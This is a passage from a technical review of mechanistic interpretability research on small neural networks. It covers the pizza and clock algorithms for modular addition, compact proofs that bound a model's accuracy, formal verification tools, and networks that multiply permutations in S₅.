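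This may explain a result that surprised Zhong and colleagues. In simple ReLU networks without attention, the difference a − b mattered much less when each number had its own input weights than when the network first added the two numbers' representations. McCracken and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a single account of both algorithms.

### A pizza network with clock logits

Yip and colleagues studied fixed-attention transformers, which should follow the pizza formula, but the clock formula fit their main example better. That network added modulo 59 with 512 ReLU neurons and four main frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). When they fitted both formulas to its logits, the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98) and the pizza formula for 86% (R² = 0.86).

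Even an R² of 0.86 is poor, because the two formulas are so similar. If a network's logits followed the pizza formula perfectly, the clock formula would still have an R² of 8/π², or about 0.81, and vice versa.

Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a small second wave in each neuron's input weights. It has twice the neuron's main frequency, and its phase is twice the main phase plus half a turn. Neurons with a main frequency of 12, for example, have a second wave at 24. For 22 it is at 15, the slower wave with the same values as 44. The second wave adds to the logits a multiple of

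−cos(2πk(a − b)/p) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The pizza algorithm fails when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. In that case, the first cosine is −1, so the whole term raises the right answer's logit.

Splitting ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2 shows how one neuron can contribute to both the pizza and the clock. The |x|/2 half produces the pizza's logits. The x/2 half would cancel if the neuron had only its main wave, but the signs of the wave at twice the frequency prevent this. When Yip and colleagues kept only the |x|/2 half, the pizza form's R² rose to 0.99 and the clock form's fell to 0.85.

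The formulas also show how large the second wave has to be. The pizza's factor is roughly 0.64 + 0.42 cos(2πk(a − b)/p), a constant plus a ripple, and the second wave contributes the same ripple with the opposite sign. Cancelling 88% of it reproduces the measured fits closely:

| Logits | R² of pizza form | R² of clock form |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, whole network | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Measured, absolute-value half only | 0.99 | 0.85 |
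| Calculated, pure pizza | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Calculated, pizza with 88% of the ripple cancelled | 0.86 | 0.99 |

This requires a second wave only about 16% as high as the main one, which would account for about 2.5% of the variation in the neuron's input. That is consistent with Yip and colleagues' finding that the main frequency accounted for more than 96% of this variation in most neurons. A neuron can therefore look almost perfectly single-frequency even though the small remainder determines which algorithm's logits the network produces. This strongly supports Yip and colleagues' objection to Gromov.

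Zhong and colleagues had already seen the same term. Their pizzas came with "accompanying pizzas" at twice the frequency, and their formula for these simplifies to the expression above. Removing the accompanying pizzas lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, so they concluded that these played no significant role in the final predictions. Both findings can be true, because the second wave changes the logits a great deal but rarely changes which one is highest.

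Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different starting weights to see how common the pattern is. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Among those 100, the doubled-phase rule held well at all main frequencies in 78, and the phases were roughly evenly spread in 54. About 84% of neurons had their second-largest wave at twice the main frequency.

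### Square waves instead of cosines

In all these networks, the main wave was a cosine. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* instead reports nearly square waves in the input weights of a network that added modulo 97, with 256 ReLU neurons and a separate input list for each number. In 212 of the neurons, nearly all the input weights were near one positive or one negative level, with intermediate values only where the sign changed. Removing the other 44 neurons lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

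The output weights were not square waves, but the rest of the formula held. In each of the 212 neurons, the input and output weights had the same main frequency, and the phase rule held almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9993.

A square wave is a sum of cosines at a main frequency and its odd multiples. The cosine at the main frequency accounts for 81% of the variation. In most of the neurons that Yip and colleagues examined, that share was above 90%, so those neurons can't have been perfect square waves. ReLU alone doesn't produce the square shape, since He and colleagues also used ReLU and found cosines. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* leaves open whether the cause is ReLU, strong weight decay or both together.

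The algebra does show why square waves suit ReLU. Suppose that the two weights s and t that enter a neuron can only be +1 or −1. Then

ReLU(s + t) = ½(1 + s)(1 + t),

since both sides equal 2 if s and t are both +1, and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side contains the product st, so the neuron multiplies its inputs exactly. Multiplication is what the cosine formula needed squaring for.

The signal-to-noise calculation from the previous section gives a ratio of 0.30 for square-wave inputs with cosine outputs, compared with 0.28 for cosine inputs. A network with square waves should therefore need about 13% fewer neurons for the same accuracy. The accuracies of the idealised networks agree with this. With 96 neurons, square waves give 65.2% and cosines 58.5%, and cosines would need about 109 neurons to reach 65.2%. Square waves are therefore a good solution for ReLU, but this doesn't prove that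 training produces them for that reason.

Training settings can also weaken the wave pattern. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, compared ReLU networks that grokked addition modulo 113 with networks that learned it steadily. Both kinds had neurons dominated by one frequency, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.53 on Gromov's measure. But when the researchers used small starting weights and stronger weight decay, deleting 95% of a network's weights reduced its accuracy by only 5%. Under these settings, the score on Gromov's measure fell almost tenfold. The networks still added well, although a single frequency described their neurons less well.

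### What "complete" can mean

A formula can account for almost all of a network's accuracy and still describe its weights incorrectly. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* replaced the square-wave network's weights with pure cosines of the same frequencies and phases, and accuracy fell only from 99.91% to 99.88%, even though the network's input weights aren't cosines. Square waves describe the weights better, but replacing the weights with them gave a slightly lower accuracy of 99.79%.

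Accuracy is a lenient standard because many different logits give the same answers. Matching the logits is stricter, and matching the weights is stricter still. Anyone who claims that an explanation is complete therefore needs to specify what it reproduces and how closely. Researchers have had a related dispute over networks that learn group operations other than modular addition.

Higher accuracy in an idealised network isn't always better evidence that the trained network follows the formula, either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* also covers networks trained on data with deliberate mistakes. With 30% of the training answers wrong, the trained network got only 0.23% of unseen pairs right. An idealised network that kept the trained network's frequencies and phases, but used square-wave inputs and cosine outputs, got 95.5% right. This is good evidence that the failed network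 contained the phase rule in some form. But only 7 of the failed network's 256 neurons had a strong periodic pattern, while the idealised network gave every neuron a full-strength wave. A faithful model of the failed network would fail too, so the gap of 95 percentage points measures how much of the network's behaviour came from weights that the formula leaves out.

The formula is most useful for studying the parts of a trained network that it doesn't predict. Nanda and colleagues found by ablation that something outside the five main frequencies slightly harmed their network, but they measured only its total effect. With a formula, researchers can subtract the predicted waves and examine each one that remains. They can measure its frequency, phase and height, then use the algebra to work out its effect on the logits. This approach showed that the second wave in the pizza network, previously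 an unexplained error, is a correction for inputs on opposite sides of the circle. Tian also used it to explain what stray waves in a few neurons do.

This works only while the remainder has a pattern. Yip and colleagues then plotted the phases of the third- and fourth-largest waves in each neuron. They found that the third wave's phase was related to the main phase in one case, but they found no relation for the fourth. The remainder after that may be noise or the effect of an unidentified mechanism, but its size is known.

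Even when the formula fits well on average, a small residual can change the network's answer where the margin is also small. Yip and colleagues therefore also treated the sum over neurons as an approximation to an integral, which let them bound part of the error for every input without running the network on each one.

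## Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

Bounds of this kind can be combined into a compact proof, which guarantees a model's accuracy with less computation than brute force. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using such proofs to test explanations. They developed the method on models that pick the largest of four numbers. They had no formula for the weights, so they reverse-engineered the models to get their explanation. Yip and colleagues later applied the method to addition, a harder task.

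### A program and an argument

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that reads the weights of a network M and returns a number between 0 and 1. The second is a mathematical argument, written once with pen and paper, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy:

C(M) ≤ accuracy(M), for every possible M.

Running the program on a particular network then proves that its accuracy is at least C(M).

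Because the argument holds for all possible weights, a mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee. The explanation only guides the choice of which quantities the program calculates exactly and which it replaces with estimates that take less computation. If the explanation is wrong, the estimates are poor and the guaranteed accuracy is low.

The written argument is short compared with the program's calculations, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. This doesn't include the time researchers spend studying the network. A proof's quality is the accuracy it guarantees divided by the network's true accuracy.

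Two extreme programs can give a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any understanding of the network. One always returns 0, which takes almost no compute but is a vacuous bound. The other is brute force, which returns the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025) also describes programs in between. For example, running a perfect network on half of the inputs and counting the other half as wrong guarantees 50% accuracy with half the compute of brute force. An explanation has to give a better bound than this for the same compute to be worth anything.

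### Assuming the worst about unexplained parts

To beat it, a program has to skip some calculations. The skipped parts of the network still affect its answers, and the argument must hold whatever values those parts take, so the program gives them the most harmful values that its other calculations haven't ruled out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal, or worst-case, ablation.

Suppose the explained part of a network gives the correct answer a margin of 5. The unexplained part usually changes the margin by less than 1, but the program has proved only that the change lies between −6 and 6. An ordinary ablation would leave the answer correct, but the worst-case margin is −1, so the program has to count this input as wrong. To count it as correct, researchers must find a way to show, with little compute, that the change is always greater than −5.

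An ordinary ablation can improve a network, as it did when Nanda and colleagues removed everything except five frequencies from their network's logits. This is good evidence that the network doesn't need the removed parts, but it doesn't show that they are harmless on every input, and the original network still runs with them.

Programs also save time by grouping inputs. A group counts as correct only if the network would be right on the group's worst input, or on an invented input that is even worse. Since each group has its own guarantee, the same proof can cover a different mix of inputs if the groups are weighted differently, although the resulting accuracy bound may be much lower.

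### How the networks find the largest number

Each input was a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there were 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers from different starting weights, each on 384,000 random sequences. Each network had one attention head and no hidden neurons. Their average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

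Apart from small terms that depend on position, the logit of a candidate answer c for the sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ is

logit(c) = Σᵢ attention(tᵢ) · copy[tᵢ, c] + direct[t₄, c].

The four attention weights are positive and add up to 1. The copy table shows how attending to a particular number affects each answer's logit. The direct table shows how the last number affects each logit without attention.

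Reverse engineering showed that the networks attend to larger numbers and copy them. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so even in a difficult sequence such as 63, 62, 62, 62, the largest number gets about 53% of the attention. In the copy table, attending to a number raises that number's logit the most. This fails for numbers up to about 6, but the failure matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. The direct table has little effect.

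### From brute force to shorter proofs

Brute force takes about 2⁴⁷ operations on this task. Gross and colleagues wrote 101 other programs, which use more or less of the explanation.

The first big reduction in checking uses only a small part of the explanation, namely that the network has the form given above and finds the answer by attending to one number. In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 8, the largest number is 50, the last is 8, and the others are 12 and 31. Because attention forms a weighted average, the worst case for the network is when these other numbers are all the same. So, roughly, if the network is right on 12, 50, 12, 8 and on 31, 50, 31, 8, as well as on a few similar sequences, it must also be right on the original.

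The program therefore has to check only combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other, of which there are at most 64³, or 262,144. It assumes the worst-case order for the rest of the sequence. It also calculates the tables once and reuses them, so each case takes little computation. This cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force.

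The program has to track how much attention each number can receive. A weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the worst item, so if the program allowed the attention to fall anywhere, the worst case would be a network that puts no attention on the largest number, and the guarantee would be 0%.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking combinations of three numbers. They use two more findings, that attention rises with the size of a number and that it hardly depends on the last number in the sequence. The program can then treat all numbers well below the largest as one case and assume that each has the most harmful row of the copy table found in that group.

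This works only if the largest number exceeds the others by a minimum gap, so the program counts sequences with a smaller gap as wrong. With the same gap g for every case, the program could certify at most about ((65 − g)/64)⁴ of the sequences, which is 94% for a gap of 2 and 72% for a gap of 6. The actual programs can use a different gap for each case, but the same trade-off applies.

The guarantee also weakens when a program finds the worst case of two terms separately. For example, one term may be at its worst when the largest number in the sequence is 10, and the other when it is 60. No sequence can satisfy both conditions, so adding the two worst values overstates the worst case. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one term into the other, so that the program treats only a small remainder separately. The remainder is small because, as reverse engineering had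 shown, some parts of the network barely vary in certain directions. This step raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about 2²¹ operations in both cases.

| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | Separate paths, attention to one number | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Best sub-cubic | Also, attention rises with size; averages moved between terms | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
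| Same, without moving averages | Attention rises with size | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention | Also, one pattern dominates the attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Simplified attention, cheapest error bound | The same pattern | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks. The simplified-attention proof takes slightly more operations than the best sub-cubic proof here. As the range of numbers grows, it needs fewer operations for the attention scores relative to the sub-cubic proof, but its total number of operations grows just as fast, because both proofs multiply out the full copy table.

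None of these proofs is useful in practice for four numbers, because brute force takes only about a minute. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes for 20 numbers and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. For five and ten numbers, it guaranteed 94.1% and 91.4%.

### How much an explanation leaves open

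The last column of the table measures how little a proof explains. Gross and colleagues define the unexplained dimensionality of a proof as how many numbers are needed to describe the network's behaviour, if the structure that the proof relies on is correct. Brute force relies on no structure, so the description needs 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs three 64 by 64 tables, plus two 64 by 4 tables for the effects of position. Together these have 12,800 entries, or roughly 2¹⁴.

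Proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter, which supports the idea that understanding makes compact proofs possible. Part of this correlation follows from how the measure is defined, since a program that treats fewer things as unknown usually has less to calculate.

The proofs that used more of the explanation gave lower guarantees, but this doesn't show that understanding lowers a guarantee, because the proofs differed in length. A shorter proof has to summarise more of the network, and each summary loses information. Testing whether a better explanation helps requires comparing proofs of the same length.

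This was possible because Gross and colleagues could run the same program on all 151 networks. Some programs assume that the table of attention scores has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same pattern. Any table is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a size called its singular value. In these networks, the largest piece was on average about 620 times as big as the second largest, but the ratio varied.

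Networks with a higher ratio, which fit the explanation better, got tighter bounds from the same program. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds, and a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of about 2.6 percentage points in the bound. The effect is in the expected direction but modest, and it concerns a single assumption about very similar networks.

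### Small errors that add up

The same rank-one assumption illustrates the main obstacle to compact proofs. The table of attention scores is the product of four weight matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the largest pieces from each matrix, and the remainder looked like random noise. They then needed to know how much it could change the difference between two attention scores.

In the network they studied most closely, the true answer is 1.85. This is harmless, because raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7 in the same units. But to find the true answer, the program has to multiply out the four matrices. Cheaper methods give much higher bounds:

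| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some, then assume the worst | 5.67 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 |
| Multiply one overall size for each matrix | 2,732 |

The bounds grow because the methods that use less compute ignore cancellation. Each entry in a product of two of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If every term is 1 or −1 at random, the sum is typically about 5.7 in size, but it can reach 32, about 5.7 times as much. Over three multiplications, the worst case can therefore exceed the typical case by a factor of about 5.7³, or 180.

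A bound of 5.67 is less than one step in attention, so the larger number is certain to get more attention. A bound of 97 is about 14 steps, so the program has to allow for the possibility that the network attends more to 50 than to 63. At most about 40% of sequences have a gap of at least 14, and the proofs that use this bound guarantee an accuracy of only 31.6%. With a bound of 2,732, any number in the sequence could get the most attention.

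Other parts of the network have the same problem. The direct table hardly affects the network's answers, yet when the program used singular values alone to bound the leftovers in that table, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

Here the program could multiply out the matrices, which is practical even for fairly large networks. But this doesn't work when there are activation functions between the matrices, as Gross pointed out to Filan. The program would have to consider all the ways the activation functions might respond, which is about as much work as running the network on every input.

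Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. They suggest settling for typical-case estimates, which assume that leftovers without known structure behave like random numbers. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has been developing such estimates. Filan suggested calculating only a random sample of the entries in a product, and Gross welcomed the idea. Gross was also advising projects that train networks further to suppress the noise.

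A typical-case estimate would no longer be a guarantee, and the assumption behind it can be wrong. The researchers replaced the leftovers in their main network with random numbers and found that the bound for the real leftovers was about four standard deviations worse than for the random ones. The real leftovers look like noise but may have some structure, possibly because large numbers are more often the right answer, so training affects them differently.

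### Machine-checked proofs and larger networks

In the original proofs, a computer runs the program, but people check the general argument, which assumes exact arithmetic even though computers round numbers. Gross and colleagues expected that existing methods could bound the rounding error, but they left this step out. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides tools that could address both problems. Its software defines, runs and verifies neural networks inside Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The software makes assumptions about rounding explicit, but someone still has to supply an explanation that makes the proof short.

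*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) used automated solvers to check claims about circuits. One task was to choose the closing quotation mark that matches an opening one. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, a circuit with three connections passed every check on all 128 inputs. The same approach failed on a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, so Somani replaced some of that network's attention heads with short programs and retrained only the parts attached to them. The rebuilt circuit gave the right answer on all 1,280 test prompts.

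Somani also proved that the answer survives any sufficiently small change to the network's final internal state. The last step from this state to the logits is linear, so the worst case has an exact formula. If each coordinate changes by at most ε, the margin over a wrong answer falls by at most

ε · Σⱼ |uⱼ − vⱼ|,

where u and v are the output weights for the right and the wrong answer. Some change of that size reaches this limit, so the bound isn't at all loose. The trouble in the attention example came from chaining several such steps. As Somani acknowledges, these results apply to the rebuilt network and the chosen prompts, not to the original model.

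Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a milder form of worst-case ablation to find circuits in vision networks. They let the parts outside a circuit take any values they could reach when the input varies within a given range. A verifier then proves that the circuit's output stays close to the whole network's. Circuits found by ordinary ablation on sampled inputs could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. The verifier's guarantees cover only small regions around chosen inputs, whereas Gross and colleagues bound accuracy over all inputs.

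Researchers have also applied verification to parts of real language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied dictionary methods on GPT-2, including sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a small number of learned features. They bounded the largest error these methods could make when synonyms replace words in a sentence. They also searched for synonyms that make the error as large as possible, to see how large it actually gets.

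Both numbers rose in the later layers, so the guarantees there are weak partly because of a poor match with the network, not just because of a loose proof. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with verification in mind lowered the guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. But Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet follow a range of inputs through the whole model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that the methods of Gross and colleagues and of Hadad and colleagues also still work only on small models.

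### Proofs as a standard for explanations

Compact proofs could be valuable even if they never certify a large model, because they provide a common standard for explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuits. It concludes that compact proofs take many of these virtues into account.

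The tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy, and the running time of the program measures its simplicity. An explanation should also be hard to vary, so that patching it to fit awkward cases makes it worse in some other way. With proofs, every extra case adds to the running time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give compact proofs only a middling rating for their use of general laws, and note that the proofs evaluate explanations but don't find them. Their assessment isn't fully independent, since Jaburi wrote one of the proofs in the paper by Gross and colleagues.

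A short proof with a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because the structure that the program relies on must be present in the weights. An ablation can't rule out rare failures in this way. A loose bound is less informative, because it may mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or only that the algebra is crude. For example, moving the averages doubled the guarantee without any new discovery about the network. An attack like Ladner and Althoff's can help tell these possibilities apart by showing how much of the error is real.

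Proofs also benefit only from understanding that saves computation. Gross and colleagues found that attention scores rise almost linearly with the size of a number, but none of their proofs uses this fact. They acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

A proof can still be useful when its overall bound is vacuous. Gross told Filan about a project on crosscoders, dictionary methods that cover several layers of a language model at once. A crosscoder describes activations as sums of features, which suggests that the features don't affect one another's contributions. A proof would have to bound any interactions between features, and Gross thought the overall bound would almost certainly be vacuous. The project therefore aimed to measure how much each interaction would add to the error, and to use the largest ones to find what the crosscoder had missed.

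## Proofs for networks that add and multiply

Gross and colleagues had no formula for their networks' weights, so their programs had to compute every margin from the trained weights. With a formula, the margin follows from algebra, and a program only has to bound how far the trained network is from the idealised one. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to prove accuracy bounds for networks that multiply permutations, a task related to modular addition but harder.

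### Margin against distance

Their check has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. Find the idealised network's margin on each input, or a lower bound on it.
3. Find an upper bound on the distance between the two networks' logits. The distance is the amount by which the right answer's logit is lower in the trained network, plus the largest difference, up or down, in any wrong answer's logit.
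4. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than the distance.

The trained network must be right on every input that step 4 counts, because no wrong answer can gain enough to overtake the right one.

The nine-neuron network that adds modulo 7 has a margin of 2.625 for unequal inputs and 10.5 for equal ones. In the worst case, the right answer's logit falls and a wrong answer's logit rises by the same amount, so each logit can be off by just under half the smaller margin. Any network whose logits all differ from the ideal ones by less than 1.3125 is therefore right on all 49 inputs, even if its weights don't look like waves.

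Measuring the logits directly would mean running the network on every input, so the program has to use the weights to bound the distance. Suppose a trained network has the formula's input weights but slightly different output weights. For any two unequal inputs, the nine neurons' activations are squares that add up to 7.5. If every output weight is within ε of the formula, no logit can change by more than 7.5ε, which is less than 1.3125 if ε is below 0.175. For equal inputs the activations add up to 18, but the margin is four times as large, so the output weights can be off by up to 0.29 without changing the answer. Comparing 63 output weights with the formula is therefore enough to prove 100% accuracy without running the network.

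In practice, the input weights differ from the formula too. Wu and colleagues bound the effect of each kind of error separately by multiplying the overall size of one list of numbers by the overall size of another. For a network with m hidden neurons and n possible answers, brute force takes about m·n³ operations, because each of the n² inputs has n logits and each logit is a sum over m neurons. The check takes about m·n². However, multiplying sizes ignores cancellation, which loosens the bounds, as it did for the networks that pick the largest number.

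### Neurons as rectangles

The formula for modular addition assumes that waves from different neurons cancel perfectly, which a ReLU network with finitely many neurons can only approximate. Yip and colleagues found a cheap way to limit the resulting error in their transformers, which add modulo 59. For a neuron with frequency k and input phase φ, the contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

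ReLU(cos(πk(a + b)/p + φ)) · cos(2πkc/p + 2φ).

It also has the pizza algorithm's factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is the same for every neuron with that frequency. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, adding them up would give an integral with an exact answer:

∫ ReLU(cos(πk(a + b)/p + φ)) · cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where φ runs from −π to π.

This works because each output phase is twice the input phase. Write θ for the angle inside the ReLU, so that φ = θ − πk(a + b)/p. This contains only half of the summed angle, but doubling φ gives the full angle, and the output weight becomes cos(2θ − 2πk(a + b − c)/p). The ReLU is positive only when θ is between −π/2 and π/2, and it is symmetric about 0, so the integral is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ over that range, which is ⅔.

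A real network approximates this area with rectangles, one for each neuron. Each rectangle's height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase, and its width is the neuron's strength, meaning the overall size of the neuron's weights.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 half depends on a and b separately, so a small table can store its effect. For the |x|/2 half, the curve's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance d from the neuron's phase, the curve is at most 2d above or below the top of the rectangle. Adding up these limits over all the rectangles, plus a term for output phases that aren't exactly double, gives a bound on the total error. Since the slope limit is the same for every a, b and c, one pass through the neurons covers all 205,379 combinations, in time linear in the number of parameters.

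The results for their main network are below. The errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 would be vacuous.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are informative, but they are at least ten times the actual errors. For frequency 12, about 0.16 of the 0.70 bound comes from output phases that aren't exactly double, and the other 0.54 comes from the roughly 116 rectangles. If the rectangles were equally wide and each was centred on its neuron's phase, the same method would give about 0.10 instead of 0.54.

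In the trained network, the rectangles' widths and the gaps between phases vary, so rectangles laid side by side drift away from the phases they belong to. The bound treats every displacement as an error in the worst direction. But a stretch of the curve with too many rectangles may be next to one with too few, and the two errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, and they take the gap between the bound and the actual error as a sign that they don't fully understand how the network integrates.

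They repeated the calculation on the 100 of their 151 networks in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. These networks had 358 main frequencies between them. For 82% of these, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median bound was 47% of the vacuous value.

The bounds limit the error in the integral, not the network's accuracy. A rough calculation suggests that they aren't yet tight enough for the margin check. Suppose the four frequencies are equally strong, a and b are equal, and there are no second waves. If each frequency contributes 1 to the right answer, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 1.89, so the margin is 2.11. The proved bounds allow each logit to change by about 1.4, so the difference between two logits could change by 2.8, more than the margin. With the actual errors, it would change by only about 0.2. Yip and colleagues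 list a bound on the complete logits as future work.

### Multiplying permutations

The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The rule must be associative, one element must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it.

The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S₅. Multiplying two permutations x and y in this group means carrying out y and then x. Unlike in addition, the order matters. A network that learns this multiplication table has 14,400 possible inputs and 120 possible answers.

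A representation of a group assigns each element a matrix so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. One representation of S₅ assigns each permutation the 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges five coordinates in the same way. All of these matrices leave the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional standard representation, which is irreducible, meaning that it can't be split into smaller representations. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The two with dimension 1 are the trivial representation and the sign, which is 1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

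For modular addition, the irreducible representations are the waves. An irreducible representation therefore does for a general group what a frequency does for addition.

### Two explanations of the same networks

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons on S₅. They proposed that a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate c. The score for c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for a·b·c⁻¹. It is largest when c is the right answer, because a·b·c⁻¹ then leaves all five objects in place. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects left in place minus 1, so the right answer scores 4 and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, score 2.

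The evidence was similar to what Nanda and colleagues had found for modular addition. In the main network, the traces for the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only those two terms, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the standard representation from the logits, the network performed worse than guessing. But they didn't work out how ReLU neurons could multiply two matrices.

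Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where it is just multiplication by 1 or −1. They found that most neurons treat permutations in batches. For example, the 24 permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1 form one batch. Such a batch is called a coset, the set of all products of one fixed element with the members of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one).

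One of their neurons tests whether the product xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose that y moves this object to place t, and that x moves the object in place s to place 1. Then xy moves the object from place 5 to place 1 only if s = t. As s goes from 1 to 5, the neuron's weight for x is 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. As t goes from 1 to 5, its weight for y is −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The two weights add up to zero exactly when s = t. If s = 2 and t = 4, they add up to 4, so the neuron becomes active and lowers the score of every answer that moves the object from place 5 to place 1.

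The neuron can't detect every mismatch. If s = 4 and t = 2, the sum is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, the same output as when s and t match. Stander and colleagues proposed that other neurons with opposite signs detect the mismatches this one misses. Knowing where all five objects go is enough to identify the permutation.

The two explanations could fit the same data because they predict similar logits. The number of objects that a·b·c⁻¹ leaves in place equals the number that a·b and c move to the same place. Counting shared cosets therefore gives the same result as the trace, apart from a constant. Stander and colleagues used a general form of this argument to show that much of the evidence for matrix multiplication supported cosets equally well.

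### Twenty-five neurons that multiply permutations

Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights, which led them to a formula for the whole calculation. For one representation ρ, the logit of a candidate z is

logit(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′).

Here a is a fixed vector, and b and b′ each run over a set of vectors that the matrices of ρ permute. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five equally spaced vectors, so the sum has 25 terms, one for each neuron.

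In this case, the vector a gives each of the five places a value, and each neuron tests whether the product moves the object in one place to another. The neuron's input is the value for s minus the value for t, as in the example above. Its output weight is −4/5 for the answers that make that move and 1/5 for all the others. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the right answer scores 8 and the best wrong answers score 6, so the margin is 2 for all 14,400 inputs.

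The formula requires different neurons to use the same five values, which the coset explanation doesn't, and sharing these values is why 25 neurons are enough. Any candidate answer makes five moves, so five neurons have a negative output weight for it. Across these five neurons, each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their inputs add up to zero. For the right answer, all five inputs are zero. For a wrong answer, they aren't all zero, so at least one is positive, and that neuron lowers the answer's logit. If the neurons used different values, all five inputs could be zero or negative for a wrong answer. ReLU would then output zero for each, and none of the five neurons would lower that answer's logit.

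The formula also makes a short proof possible. Since the permutations only shuffle the vectors, the logits depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, whichever two permutations the network is multiplying. A single run of the idealised network therefore gives the margin for every input.

Two neurons are enough for the sign representation. They can add 1 to every answer with the same sign as the right one and subtract 1 from the rest. In the example, the right answer rises from 8 to 9. The best wrong answers differ from it by a single swap, so they have the opposite sign and fall from 6 to 5. Some other wrong answers rise from 4 to 5, but none is higher, so the margin doubles from 2 to 4.

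Wu and colleagues also proved that a neuron's input weights fit the formula if and only if they use a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. The two earlier papers were right about the individual neurons but did not fully explain how the neurons combine.

### Why networks learn some representations more often

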